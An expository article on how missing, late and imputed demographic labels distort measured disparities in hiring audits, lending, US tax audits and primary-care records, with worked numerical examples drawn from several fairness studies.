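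### Missing labels in New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing data than with complete data.

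As published, 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. To find out how much the missing labels could matter, the researchers calculated bounds for one group at a time. If a tool selected s of a group's n labelled applicants, and x applicants have no label, the group's selection rate must lie between

s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

The researchers divided these limits by the published rate of the most selected group. 70% of the resulting ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that unlabelled applicants had the same group proportions as labelled ones, the share fell to 28%.

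The lower limit assumes that every unlabelled applicant belongs to one group and that the tool rejected them all, so the 70% is not an estimate of how many ratios really were that low. For the invented employer, this assumption gives group B a selection rate of 70 in 400 and a ratio of 0.44. If the audit also reported that the tool selected 60 of the unlabelled applicants, at most 140 rejected ones could belong to group B, and the limit would rise to 0.51. Both ratios are above 0.38 because this method keeps group A's rate at 40%. Audits would be more informative if they had to include the number of unlabelled applicants selected.

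Missing labels matter most for small groups. Many audits had so few Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants that a little missing data made almost any ratio possible. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Complete labels would not have fixed the roughly 16% of audit reports that used test data instead of data from real applicants. In some cases, the auditors had generated the scores at random.

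### Predicting race from names and addresses

US evaluators who have names and addresses often impute race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A later version, BIFSG, adds first names. Both apply Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new information. For BIFSG, the probability that a person belongs to race R is proportional to

P(R) × P(F | R) × P(S | R) × P(G | R),

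where F is the person's first name, S the surname and G the place of residence. Dividing by the total for all races makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a random person is Black are 12 to 88. If the person's surname is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds double to 24 to 88. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in the person's neighbourhood, the odds triple to 72 to 88, a probability of 45%. A first name that is twice as common among Black people as among others raises the probability to 62%.

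Multiplying the terms assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. That assumption is probably false, since immigrants from one country may share surnames and live near each other, but the method has performed well in many settings.

Even accurate probabilities can give the wrong disparity. BISG supported a $98 million fine against a US car-loan company, and later research suggested that the method overstated disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explained how this happens. In one of their examples, a lender serves two neighbourhoods:

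| Neighbourhood | Group A, loans approved | Group B, loans approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Low income | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |

The lender approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B, a disparity of 10 points. An evaluator who has only addresses knows that each person in the high-income neighbourhood has a 70% chance of belonging to group A. Evaluators commonly assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a threshold, such as 50%. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood then counts as group A, with an approval rate of 73%, and everyone else counts as group B, with a rate of 27%. The estimated disparity is 46 points.

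The probabilities are exactly right, but the errors in assigning people to groups are related to whether they got loans. The members of group B counted as group A are those in the richer neighbourhood, and most of them got loans.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting people instead. Each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B. This gives a disparity of 18 points, which is closer to the true value but still too high. The weighted estimate is correct if the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood, but here group B's rate is higher in both. If group A's rate were instead 10 points higher in both, the true disparity would be 30 points and the weighted estimate only 22. Weighting therefore understates the disparity when a lender treats group B worse than group A within the same neighbourhood, a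 case regulators would particularly want to detect.

The researchers also tested both methods on public mortgage data, using only location to predict race. The threshold method generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended strongly on the threshold. The weighted method tended to understate the disparity.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used imputed race to bound the disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers imputed it with BIFSG for about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated that the audit rate was 2.9 to 4.7 times as high for Black taxpayers as for others, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points,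 which is large given an overall audit rate of 0.54%.

The lower end of the range comes from the weighted estimator and the upper end from the linear estimator. The linear estimator fits a straight line to audits against the predicted probability of being Black, then takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. The invented figures below show how both estimators work.

| Neighbourhood | Audits of Black residents | Audits of other residents |
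|---|---|---|
| First | 150 of 5,000 (3%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) |
| Second | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |

The audit rate is 2.8% for Black residents and 1.4% for others, a disparity of 1.5 points before rounding. The weighted estimator gives 0.7 points. The overall audit rate is 2.5% in the first neighbourhood, where half the residents are Black, and 1.1% in the second, where a tenth are. The linear estimator extends this increase of 1.4 points over 40 points of probability of being Black to the full 100, which gives 3.5 points, so the true disparity lies between the two estimates.

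Elzayn and colleagues proved when this happens. Let D be the true disparity, Y whether the IRS audits a person, B whether the person is Black, and b the predicted probability that they are. In a large sample, the two estimators approach

weighted = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

linear = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same predicted probability, Black people have a higher audit rate. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher predicted probability have a higher audit rate. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate too high. When both are negative, the reverse is true.

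There were reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black households have lower marriage rates, and unmarried taxpayers may be more likely to be audited over tax credits for children. Names and addresses don't fully capture this difference in marriage rates, which would make the first covariance positive. Some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, and low-income taxpayers who claim certain credits are audited more, which would make the second covariance positive.

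The researchers checked these expectations against voter registration records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47% of records, about 2.5 million people, and both covariances were positive. This is good evidence for North Carolina's registered voters, but extending it to the whole country requires assuming that the same pattern holds elsewhere. The researchers did reweight some of their checks to match the US population, and they reached similar conclusions using other ways of predicting race.

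When the researchers dropped the assumption and calculated bounds that allowed every possible relationship between race and audits, they could not tell which group the IRS audited more often.

Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants, the audit rate was 2.9 to 4.4 times as high for Black taxpayers as for others. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically and without knowing race, but its main selection programme targets overclaimed credits rather than total underpaid tax. Simulations showed that if the IRS targeted total underpayment, it would audit Black claimants at a lower rate than others, because it would focus more on hidden business income and the claimants who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. The IRS would also recover more money, but each audit would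 cost more.

An audit can harm people even if they have done nothing wrong. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that the IRS often freezes refunds during an audit and eligible workers can lose the credit if they cannot navigate the process.

### What a small labelled sample adds

If the two covariances have opposite signs, the weighted and linear estimates are either both too high or both too low. In Chen and colleagues' lending example, both are too high. Group B has a higher approval rate than group A in the same neighbourhood, and both groups have higher approval rates in the richer neighbourhood. The true disparity is 10 points, but the weighted estimate is 18 points and the linear estimate is 115, which is impossible because a disparity can't exceed 100 points.

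An evaluator can detect this by obtaining labels for some people. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues) uses a small labelled sample to check that the covariances have the same sign, then calculates the bounds from the full dataset. In tests on voter and criminal justice data, these bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those of earlier methods. The paper also extends the approach to other measures, such as the disparity in true positive rates, by applying the same formulas only to people who would succeed.

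The labelled people must come from the same population as everyone else. A voluntary survey, such as the one Meta began using to ask some users about their race, may not meet this condition. The sample must also be large if the decision is rare. At an audit rate of 0.54%, a random sample of 2,000 taxpayers would include about 11 audits, which is too few to estimate the disparity directly and probably too few to check the covariances.

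### Outcomes that exist only for accepted people

Even with complete group labels, a bank faces the problem of selective labels, because it can usually test a new model only on past borrowers. In the invented example below, this test misses a large disparity.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, received a loan under the old model | 80 | 40 |
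| Past borrowers the new model accepts | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Refused applicants the new model accepts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| New model's true positive rate among all who would repay | 78% | 54% |

Among past borrowers who repaid, the new model's true positive rate is 90% in both groups. Among everyone who would repay, the rate differs by 24 points between the groups, because the new model is much less likely to accept people whom the old one refused, and more of those people belong to group B. Collecting more data on past borrowers would not reveal this disparity.

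Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, report a case of this from New York's police stops. Kallus and Zhou had trained a classifier on people the police had searched, using a method meant to ensure equal opportunity. In the city's general population, the classifier would have targeted 14–15% of innocent Black people and up to 20% of innocent white Hispanic people, but only 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people.

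Goel and colleagues used causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, to work out which quantities an evaluator can recover from such records. They considered datasets that leave out refused people entirely. To calculate a true positive rate for all applicants in group g, an evaluator needs

Σ P(x | g) P(Y = 1 | x, g) P(D = 1 | x, g) ÷ Σ P(x | g) P(Y = 1 | x, g),

summed over every combination x of recorded facts, such as income and credit history. The first term, P(x | g), is how common that kind of applicant is in the group. The second is the chance that such a person would repay, and the third is the chance that the new model accepts them. The evaluator can get the third term by running the model, but whether the others are recoverable depends on how the institution made its past decisions:

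| Who made the past decisions | Chance of repayment for a given kind of applicant | How common each kind of applicant is |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm using only recorded facts | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person who also used unrecorded facts that affect repayment only through the recorded ones | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person who also used unrecorded facts that affect repayment directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

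Advice from an algorithm doesn't change the results for human decisions. The last row covers many real cases. For example, a judge deciding on bail may notice that a defendant's family has come to court. If family support also makes reoffending less likely, the people the judge releases will reoffend less than detained people with the same records would have.

An institution can fix the last column by keeping the applications of people it refuses. The middle column is harder to fix. Even when decisions are automated, the institution can learn from its records how a given kind of applicant repays only if some applicants of that kind received loans. Otherwise, any estimate is an extrapolation.

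Goel and colleagues also deleted records from complete datasets to imitate past refusals, then trained several fairness algorithms on what remained. One algorithm, meant to equalise false positive rates, had a disparity of 0.7 points on the incomplete data and 7.3 points on the complete data.

### Keeping a policy fair without all the outcomes

Selective labels cause more trouble when a lender keeps updating its policy, because each policy determines which outcomes the lender sees next. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied this problem in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* and proved that zero disparity among accepted people does not guarantee zero disparity among all applicants. For equal opportunity, the disparity among accepted people is always zero, so an algorithm learns nothing from trying to reduce it.

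An obvious alternative is to predict the missing outcomes. But even if the predictions are equally inaccurate for both groups, they can distort the disparity. The researchers showed that, for the share of each group that would repay,

estimated disparity = true disparity + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is a group's refusal rate and e is the average error of the predictions for its refused members. Suppose a bank refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and overestimates repayment by 10 points among refused people in both. It then overestimates group A's overall repayment rate by 2 points and group B's by 6, so group A's lead looks 4 points smaller than it is.

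Their algorithm, SELLF, limits this error in two ways. When learning to predict outcomes, it gives more weight to accepted people who resemble refused ones. It also penalises policies under which accepted and refused people differ too much, which encourages the lender to accept some applicants it is unsure about. The researchers compared SELLF with four methods that either ignored fairness or measured it only among accepted people, and with a version of one of them that had access to every outcome. They aimed for a disparity of at most 5 points.

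| Simulated setting and measure | Four methods without refused people's outcomes | SELLF | Method that sees all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, true positive rate | 30–41 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Bail, share of correct decisions | 6–13 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Exam preparation, share who would pass | 14–18 points | 12 points | 12 points |

In the lending simulation, the lender using SELLF started with 1,000 units of money and held an average of 1,246 over the run. Lenders using the four methods with large disparities averaged about 1,630, and the lender using the method that had data on all outcomes averaged 1,157. SELLF did better than that method because it accepted more people. In the exam setting, no method reached the target, because students' starting positions mattered more than who got a place.

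SELLF's guarantee holds only if every kind of person the policy might refuse had some chance of acceptance earlier. The researchers tested a version that always refused people whose chance of acceptance was below 25%, and its disparity in lending was still only about 5 points. However, SELLF learned its policies over 500,000 simulated steps, and the researchers acknowledge that learning by trial on real people may not be feasible where decisions have serious consequences.

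The IRS gets some of the missing outcomes by auditing about 14,000 or 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, including those of people it would otherwise have left alone. Elzayn and colleagues needed those audits to simulate other selection rules. A bank could do something similar by lending to a small random share of applicants below its cut-off. Some of them would default, which would cost the bank money and damage the borrowers' credit.

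### Missing entries that look like zeros

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies cases where, unlike in the cases above, the evaluator doesn't know which entries are missing. For example, a US county may have records of mental health treatment for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not for people with private insurance. A privately insured parent who had five appointments would then have zero in the county's data, the same as a parent who had none. Differential under-reporting occurs when such gaps are more common in one group than another.

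The researchers tested the effects of under-reporting with one county's records of newborn children. They built a model to predict which children the authorities would remove from their families within three years, similar to one that Allegheny County uses to offer voluntary support. When they set all behavioural health data to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The real effect may be larger, because the original data probably already lacked many private treatments. Whether the extra selection harms families depends on whether they receive help or an investigation.

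Standard remedies did not work reliably. Removing the behavioural health data reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families, and led the model to select more Black families when it flagged less than about 7% of the population. Imputing every zero also caused problems in a test on criminal records, because many people really had no previous convictions.

The researchers propose estimating how often each group's entries go unrecorded, then correcting both the model's training and its predictions. For the predictions, they replace each zero with the average true value among people whose record shows zero. If 30 of 100 such parents actually averaged four private appointments and the rest had none, that value is 1.2. In the test on criminal records, these corrections reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. But their method for estimating the under-reporting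 rate assumes entries go missing at random within each group. If people with many appointments are more likely to go private, the correction will be too small.

### Why no imputation method is always best

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) proved in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that filling in a missing value with the average for the person's own group can make the data less accurate for the group this is meant to help. Evaluators often use this method because it seems fairer than using the average for everyone.

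Suppose doctors mainly weigh patients who look heavy. The recorded weights average 90 kg in a disadvantaged group and 80 kg in the whole population. The population average is the better replacement for the group's missing weights if those weights average 78 kg, but the group average is better if they average 88 kg. The recorded weights are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which average to use.

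The researchers then simulated 100,000 patients from a majority group and 1,000 from a marginalised one, and removed test results in three ways. In the first, the marginalised group had less access to tests. In the second, doctors followed guidelines that depended on another recorded symptom. In the third, whether a result was recorded depended on the result itself, as when doctors order a test only if they expect it to show something. A different imputation method produced the smallest gap in predictive accuracy between the groups in each case:

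- With unequal access, it was the group average.
- With guidelines, it was a method that predicts each missing value from the patient's other data without using their group.
- When recording depended on the result, it was a similar method that used the group and also told the model which values had been missing.

All the methods had similar accuracy for the population as a whole, so the choice between them was easy to overlook. When access was unequal, however, switching from the population average to the group average improved accuracy for the marginalised group by more than 0.1, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

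Knowing why data are missing can help an evaluator choose a method. Clinic staff may know, for instance, whether they skip a test because of its cost or because a patient seems healthy. If the reason is unknown, the evaluator should repeat the assessment with several methods and report whether the disparity changes in size or direction.

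## Measuring the error caused by late group labels

Evaluators who leave out people without group labels can rarely measure the resulting error unless the labels arrive later. Gosciak and colleagues repeated early assessments of US primary-care records using labels that arrived late, and compared the results. The early assessments understated how common most conditions and tests were, by about 2 percentage points on average nationally and by far more in some practices. The errors in disparities were smaller, because the errors in two groups' rates partly cancel.

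### Records that keep their history

The study used the American Family Cohort, a research dataset drawn from a registry of the American Board of Family Medicine. More than 1,000 practices in all 50 states share patient records with the registry, which helps them report the quality of their care to the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency.

Each update to this dataset adds a new dated entry and keeps the old one, so researchers can reconstruct what an evaluator would have known about a patient on any earlier date. In many other databases, filling in a blank field leaves no record that it was ever blank.

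The researchers started with 7.8 million patients and selected 5,310,700 who were adults in 2018 and had a race or ethnicity on record by early 2024. They left out about 900,000 patients who had no usable label by then. They sorted the entries into standard federal categories and treated an entry of only "not Hispanic" as missing. They used the first report for the fewer than 1% of patients who had reported their race more than once.

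### When a label counts as late

A patient's reporting delay starts once the data include the patient's date of birth and the patient's practice has reported any patient's race. It ends when the patient's own race appears. Suppose a practice first reports any patient's race in March 2015. A patient whose date of birth arrives in June 2016 and whose race arrives in June 2018 has a delay of two years. If the date of birth had arrived in 2014, the delay would start in March 2015, so the period before the practice reported anyone's race would not count toward it.

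By this definition, over 73% of the patients had some delay, and more than half had one of at least 60 days. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that routine quarterly assessments would probably discard most patients. This is more likely to happen with new patients than with established ones. For example, someone whose date of birth arrived in 2014 and whose race arrived in 2016 had a long delay, but an evaluator could still include them in 2018. The first assessment would have left out 41% of the group that the researchers followed from early 2018.

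The dates record when information reached the data provider, not when a patient gave it to the clinic. A receptionist may have entered a patient's race on the first visit, months before the registry next collected the practice's files, so the clinic's staff could have used that label before an outside evaluator could. The study therefore measures the errors of someone working from the registry. A practice assessing its own records might make smaller errors.

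### How late labels distort a disparity

To isolate the effect of late group labels, the researchers took 1,776,729 patients and fixed their health outcomes as of the first quarter of 2018. They then calculated each group's rates using only the labels available just after the quarter ended, when 59.06% of the patients had one. They repeated the calculation as more labels arrived. Because the outcomes were fixed, any change in a rate came from the labels.

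Prevalence is the share of a group with a given outcome, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. The two measures of error are

prevalence error = final prevalence − initial prevalence

disparity error = final disparity − initial disparity.

A positive prevalence error means that the first estimate was too low. The invented example below has two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
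| Early labels | 600 | 900 |
| Cases among them | 180 (30%) | 270 (30%) |
| Late labels | 400 | 100 |
| Cases among them | 160 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Initial prevalence | 30% | 30% |
| Final prevalence | 34% | 31% |
| Prevalence error | 4 points | 1 point |

The first assessment finds no disparity, but the final one finds one of 3 points. Among late reporters, the two groups are equally ill, and the same is true among early reporters. The error arises because late reporters are sicker than early ones and group A has more late reporters.

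In general, if a share L of a group has late labels, then

prevalence error = L × (prevalence among late reporters − prevalence among early reporters).

For group A this is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, and for group B it is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. The disparity error is the difference, 3 points. If 40% of group B's labels had also been late, both groups' rates would have been 4 points too low and the disparity would have been correct. Two groups with equal shares of late labels can still have a disparity error if late reporters are much sicker than early ones in only one group.

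### National errors

The study covered five racial and ethnic groups and six outcomes: three diagnoses, two procedures and the HbA1c blood test, which doctors use to monitor diabetes. All figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Range of prevalence errors across groups | Average prevalence error | Average disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.26 to 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hypertension | 0.54 to 2.09 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
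| Depression | 0.35 to 1.63 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | −0.18 to 1.38 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram | 1.07 to 5.00 | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| HbA1c test | 3.60 to 5.56 | 4.78 | 1.34 |

The average prevalence error over all groups and outcomes was 2.15 points. Electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests accounted for most of it, and the average error for the other four outcomes was about 1 point. Some errors were large relative to the rates. For white patients' HbA1c tests, the first assessment was 38% below the final rate.

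HbA1c tests also show how errors cancel. The first estimate was 5.26 points too low for Black patients and 5.34 points too low for white patients, so the disparity between them was off by less than 0.1 points. For electrocardiograms, however, the error was 4.85 points for white patients but only 1.07 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the disparity between those groups was off by almost 4 points.

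Early assessments understated some disparities and overstated others, so an evaluator could not have corrected them by assuming that the error always runs in one direction. The researchers compared every pair of groups in repeated random resamples of the data. Early assessments understated the disparity in 74% of comparisons for depression and 65% for hypertension, but overstated it in 52% for diabetes and 56% for depression screening. In another 5–14% of comparisons, depending on the outcome, the early assessment had the wrong group ahead, which can happen even with a small error if the two groups' rates are close.

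Most of the error had disappeared three years after the first assessment, when 99.85% of the patients had labels and the average prevalence error was below 0.1 points.

These figures probably overstate the error in a typical quarter. Gosciak and colleagues chose early 2018 partly because its average delay was high. When they repeated the analysis for early 2019, late labels changed the estimates only slightly. The effect was much larger for early 2017. An evaluator therefore can't take 2.15 points as a standard correction, even for this registry.

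The researchers also assessed each quarter of 2018, and late labels affected all four. Late labels can create false trends. Suppose group A's true prevalence stays at 34% all year, but each quarter's first estimate is 30%. An analyst who compares the completed figure for the first quarter with the first estimate for the fourth will see a 4-point improvement that never happened. Gosciak and colleagues point out that decision-makers may have to choose between a prompt estimate and an accurate one.

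### Larger errors in states and practices

In 37 states the average prevalence error was at least as high as the national figure, although in California it was only 1.20 points. Arkansas had the clearest hidden disparity. Just after the first quarter of 2018, the state's Asian and Pacific Islander patients and its Hispanic patients appeared to have almost the same prevalence of hypertension. Three years later, the estimated disparity for that same quarter was more than 5 points, and the two groups' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Someone allocating funds for blood-pressure programmes in 2018 would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

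The first national assessment also understated similar disparities, but by less. The table's underlying figures imply an error of about 1 point in the hypertension disparity between Hispanic patients and American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

In individual practices, 13.39% of the prevalence estimates were off by more than 10 percentage points, although most errors were close to zero. Some of the large errors probably reflect small numbers of patients. Suppose a practice has 12 Black patients, seven of whom have early labels. If one of the seven and two of the other five have diabetes, the measured rate rises from 14% to 25% when the late labels arrive. That could easily happen by chance, even if patients with late labels are no sicker in general. The early figure would still mislead the practice's managers, but the 13.39% is weak evidence of how strongly delay and illness are connected.

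### Who had late labels

Patients with late labels differed from the rest in age, race, health and how often they visited.

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| White | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Average visits per year | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Hypertension | 20.2% | 26.9% |
| HbA1c test | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Practice also supplied data from a practice management system | 9.9% | 5.1% |

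The health figures include anything ever recorded for a patient. Patients with late labels had their first recorded visit more than a year earlier on average, so they had more time to receive a diagnosis or test. This may account for part of the difference, but it can't explain the changes in the 2018 estimates, which count only outcomes from a single quarter.

People who visit more often get their labels later, even though staff have more chances to ask them. The selection of patients may explain this. Someone who visits once without giving their race and never returns may never get a label, and the study excludes such people. So those who got a label late are more likely to be people who kept coming back.

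Gosciak and colleagues considered four causes of delay:

- **Reluctance to answer.** If white patients had more late labels because they were more hesitant, they should be over-represented among people whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race. The researchers found only small differences, so reluctance probably wasn't a major cause.
- **Complicated records.** Patients with several conditions may generate more paperwork, which could delay the completion of their basic details. This would explain why sicker patients had later labels, but the researchers could not test it directly.
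- **Incomplete registration visits.** Staff may fail to ask for a patient's race at a first visit and do so at the next. When the researchers ignored the first date on which each patient's date of birth appeared, the share of patients with a delay fell by about 20 points. Most of the delayed patients still had one.
- **Record systems.** Patients without delays more often came from practices that used practice management software, which automates billing and administration. They also more often came from practices that sent updates to the registry themselves, as well as having the registry extract data at intervals. Delay rates differed considerably between brands of record software.

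The researchers worked with de-identified records and could not interview patients or clinic staff. Their comparisons therefore show which patients and practices had delays, but not whether changing the software would remove those delays.

### Why imputation helped rates more than disparities

The researchers also tested whether an evaluator could avoid waiting by predicting race from names and addresses with BIFSG. They weighted patients by the predicted probabilities and compared the results with the estimates made three years later.

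BIFSG significantly reduced the average prevalence error for all six outcomes, though sometimes by little. It significantly reduced the average disparity error for only three: diabetes, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests. Imputation brings the patients without labels back into the calculation, which removes much of the general underestimate. But it often overestimated prevalence for minority groups and never did so for white patients. Suppose the final rates for two groups are 20% and 18%:

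| | Group A | Group B | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early labels only | 15% | 13% | 2 points |
| Imputed race | 21% | 17% | 4 points |
| Final labels | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Imputation reduces the average prevalence error from 5 points to 1 but makes the disparity estimate worse. The early estimates were too low by the same amount for both groups, so the estimated disparity was correct. The imputed estimates are too high for one group and too low for the other, so the estimated disparity is now twice its true size.

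BIFSG also predicted some groups better than others. It scored 93.6 for Hispanic patients but only 67.5 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. An evaluator who judged the method by its accuracy for the larger groups could put too much trust in the disparities it estimates for the smaller ones.

### People who never got a label

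The study's final estimates include every label that arrived but leave out people whose labels never arrived. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, studied such people by linking records from the same registry to responses collected by the US Census Bureau. They obtained a Census label for 5.86 million patients, 19.3% of whom had no race or ethnicity in their health records.

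Missing labels followed a different pattern from late ones. Among patients who eventually got a label, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients tended to get theirs sooner than white patients. But Ouyang and colleagues found that 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had no label in their health records, compared with 17.7% of white patients. Measuring only how quickly labels arrived would therefore have made Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients' records look better than white patients' records.

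Unlabelled people also differed in health. Between 2010 and 2021, 12.4% of white patients with a label in their health records had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, compared with 7.1% of those known to be white only from Census data. Adding people with no label therefore lowers white patients' diabetes rate, whereas late labels raised it in the earlier study. Including every late label may therefore not bring the estimate closer to the rate for all patients. The two studies don't show how often it fails to do so, because one counted diagnoses in a single quarter and the other over 12 years.

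Census labels also widened the diabetes disparity between Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and white patients, from 1.4 to 5.5 points. Most of this change came from conflicting labels, because people identified as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander only in their health records had relatively little diabetes and left the group when the researchers switched to Census labels. Overall, the two sources disagreed for 8.0% of the people with a label in both. Ouyang and colleagues do not treat the Census answer as correct, since 5.1% of people who answered both the 2020 Census and another Census Bureau survey between 2019 and 2022 also gave conflicting answers, and waiting for a label to arrive does not resolve this kind of uncertainty.

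### Other limits of the study

Gosciak and colleagues delayed only the race labels. They treated the health outcomes for early 2018 as already known, although diagnoses and test records can also arrive late. An evaluator working in April 2018 might have lacked both race labels and outcomes, and the combined error could be larger or smaller than the error from late labels alone.

They also measured health outcomes, not a predictive model's errors. The same arithmetic applies to a model's true positive rate if the evaluator considers only people who have the condition the model is meant to detect. Suppose 40% of such people in one group have late labels, and the model detects 90% of them but 80% of those with early labels. The group's measured true positive rate will rise from 80% to 84% as the labels arrive. The researchers recommend studying whether real models perform differently for people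 with late labels, which is still unknown.

The setting also limits how widely the results apply. The patients used US primary care and were not a representative sample of the population. Hospitals and emergency departments register patients differently, so delays in recording group labels there may affect different groups.

### Comparable evidence from elsewhere

No published study appears to have repeated the measurement on another large dataset with dated labels. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* (Banschbach, Singleton and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest comparison, a small one from a US registry of children with arthritis. Six centres had no race on record for 29% of 2,359 patients. Over six months, staff reduced this share to 2%, mainly by copying information from health records.

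Patients whose labels were recovered were more often Hispanic or in the registry's "Other" racial category than patients labeled from the start. The main result was still that Black patients had significantly higher odds than white patients of having more than mild disease at their first follow-up, and the odds ratios before and after the labels arrived did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence against the idea that completing the labels will usually overturn a finding. Only 105 patients had been recorded as Black at the start, and half of the patients without a race or ethnicity label also lacked a disease score, so recovering their labels added nothing to the comparison.

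The registry also provides firmer evidence for the suspicion that record systems cause many gaps. The share of patients without a label ranged from 0.5% at the best centre to 99% at the worst. The centre with the most missing labels sent its data electronically, and nobody had connected the race field in its health records to the one in the registry. In this case, however, the label was missing until staff intervened.

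A much larger study, *Improvements in data completeness in health information systems reveal racial inequalities* (Coelho, Rocha and Hone, 2024), found that racial disparities in Brazilian hospital admissions grew as records became more complete. The share of publicly funded admissions without a recorded race fell from 34.7% in 2010 to 21.2% in 2020. For motorcycle accidents, the Black admission rate rose from 0.92 times the white rate in early 2012 to 1.53 times in early 2021.

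Missing labels affect this calculation differently from the one in the US study, where an unlabelled patient dropped out of both the numerator and the denominator. Coelho and colleagues divided labelled admissions by population figures from a household survey, so an unlabelled admission lowered a group's rate while the patient still counted in its population. If the true ratio was 1.53 throughout and labelling was equally complete for both groups by 2021, Black patients' admissions in 2012 would have had to be labelled only about 60% as often as white patients' (44% against 73%, for example). That is possible, but the researchers compared different years and did not fill in the old records. They note that access to health care improved and more Brazilians came to identify as Black over the period, so they can't attribute the change to better labelling.

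Missing labels may distort comparisons between places as well as between groups. *Modeling the Potential Impact of Missing Race and Ethnicity Data* reports that 31.93% of US chlamydia diagnoses in 2018 lacked race and ethnicity. Across states and years, the share missing for chlamydia and gonorrhoea ranged from 0% to 96.2%. The study did not track how many of the missing labels arrived later.

### Delays and incentives

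*Bias Delayed* warns that providers might exploit reporting delays. This warning matters most where money depends on the results, as in Michigan's Medicaid programme, which links payments and bonuses to reductions in racial disparities on five measures, including HbA1c testing.

In the example with two groups of 1,000, suppose a clinic earns a bonus if its disparity is below 2 points. Even if nobody at the clinic planned it, the clinic would qualify at the first assessment, when the disparity appeared to be zero, but not at the final one, when it was 3 points.

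A clinic could also influence the result by choosing which missing labels to complete first. Group A has 240 healthy patients with late labels. If staff completed 200 of those before the audit and left the rest, the audit would find 180 cases among 800 labelled patients, a rate of 22.5%. Group A would then appear 7.5 points healthier than group B, although it is 3 points less healthy. The study found no evidence that any provider had done this, but it would be hard to detect, because every label the auditor checked would be correct.

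## Repeating an old assessment when missing data arrive

Gosciak and colleagues could recompute their early figures because the registry they used keeps every dated entry. Few evaluators have such records. More often, a new file arrives months or years after the first assessment and differs from the old one in several ways. Researchers have still revisited findings about a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, mortgage lending across the United States and checks on student grants in the Netherlands. They found a disparity again in each case, about the same size in Pennsylvania, smaller in mortgage lending and apparently larger in the Netherlands. Several secondary conclusions disappeared or reversed.

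### A procedure for repeating an assessment

The aim is to find out what the first assessment would have shown if the missing data had been available. An evaluator can do this in six steps:

1. Keep the original data vintage, the code, the software versions and the published results. Run the old code on the old data first. If it does not give the published figure, any later change will be hard to interpret.
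2. Before opening the new data, write down what result would change the conclusion.
3. Run the old code on the new data without altering anything else.
4. Make any other corrections one at a time, and record the result after each.
5. Publish the old and new results together, including those that stayed the same.
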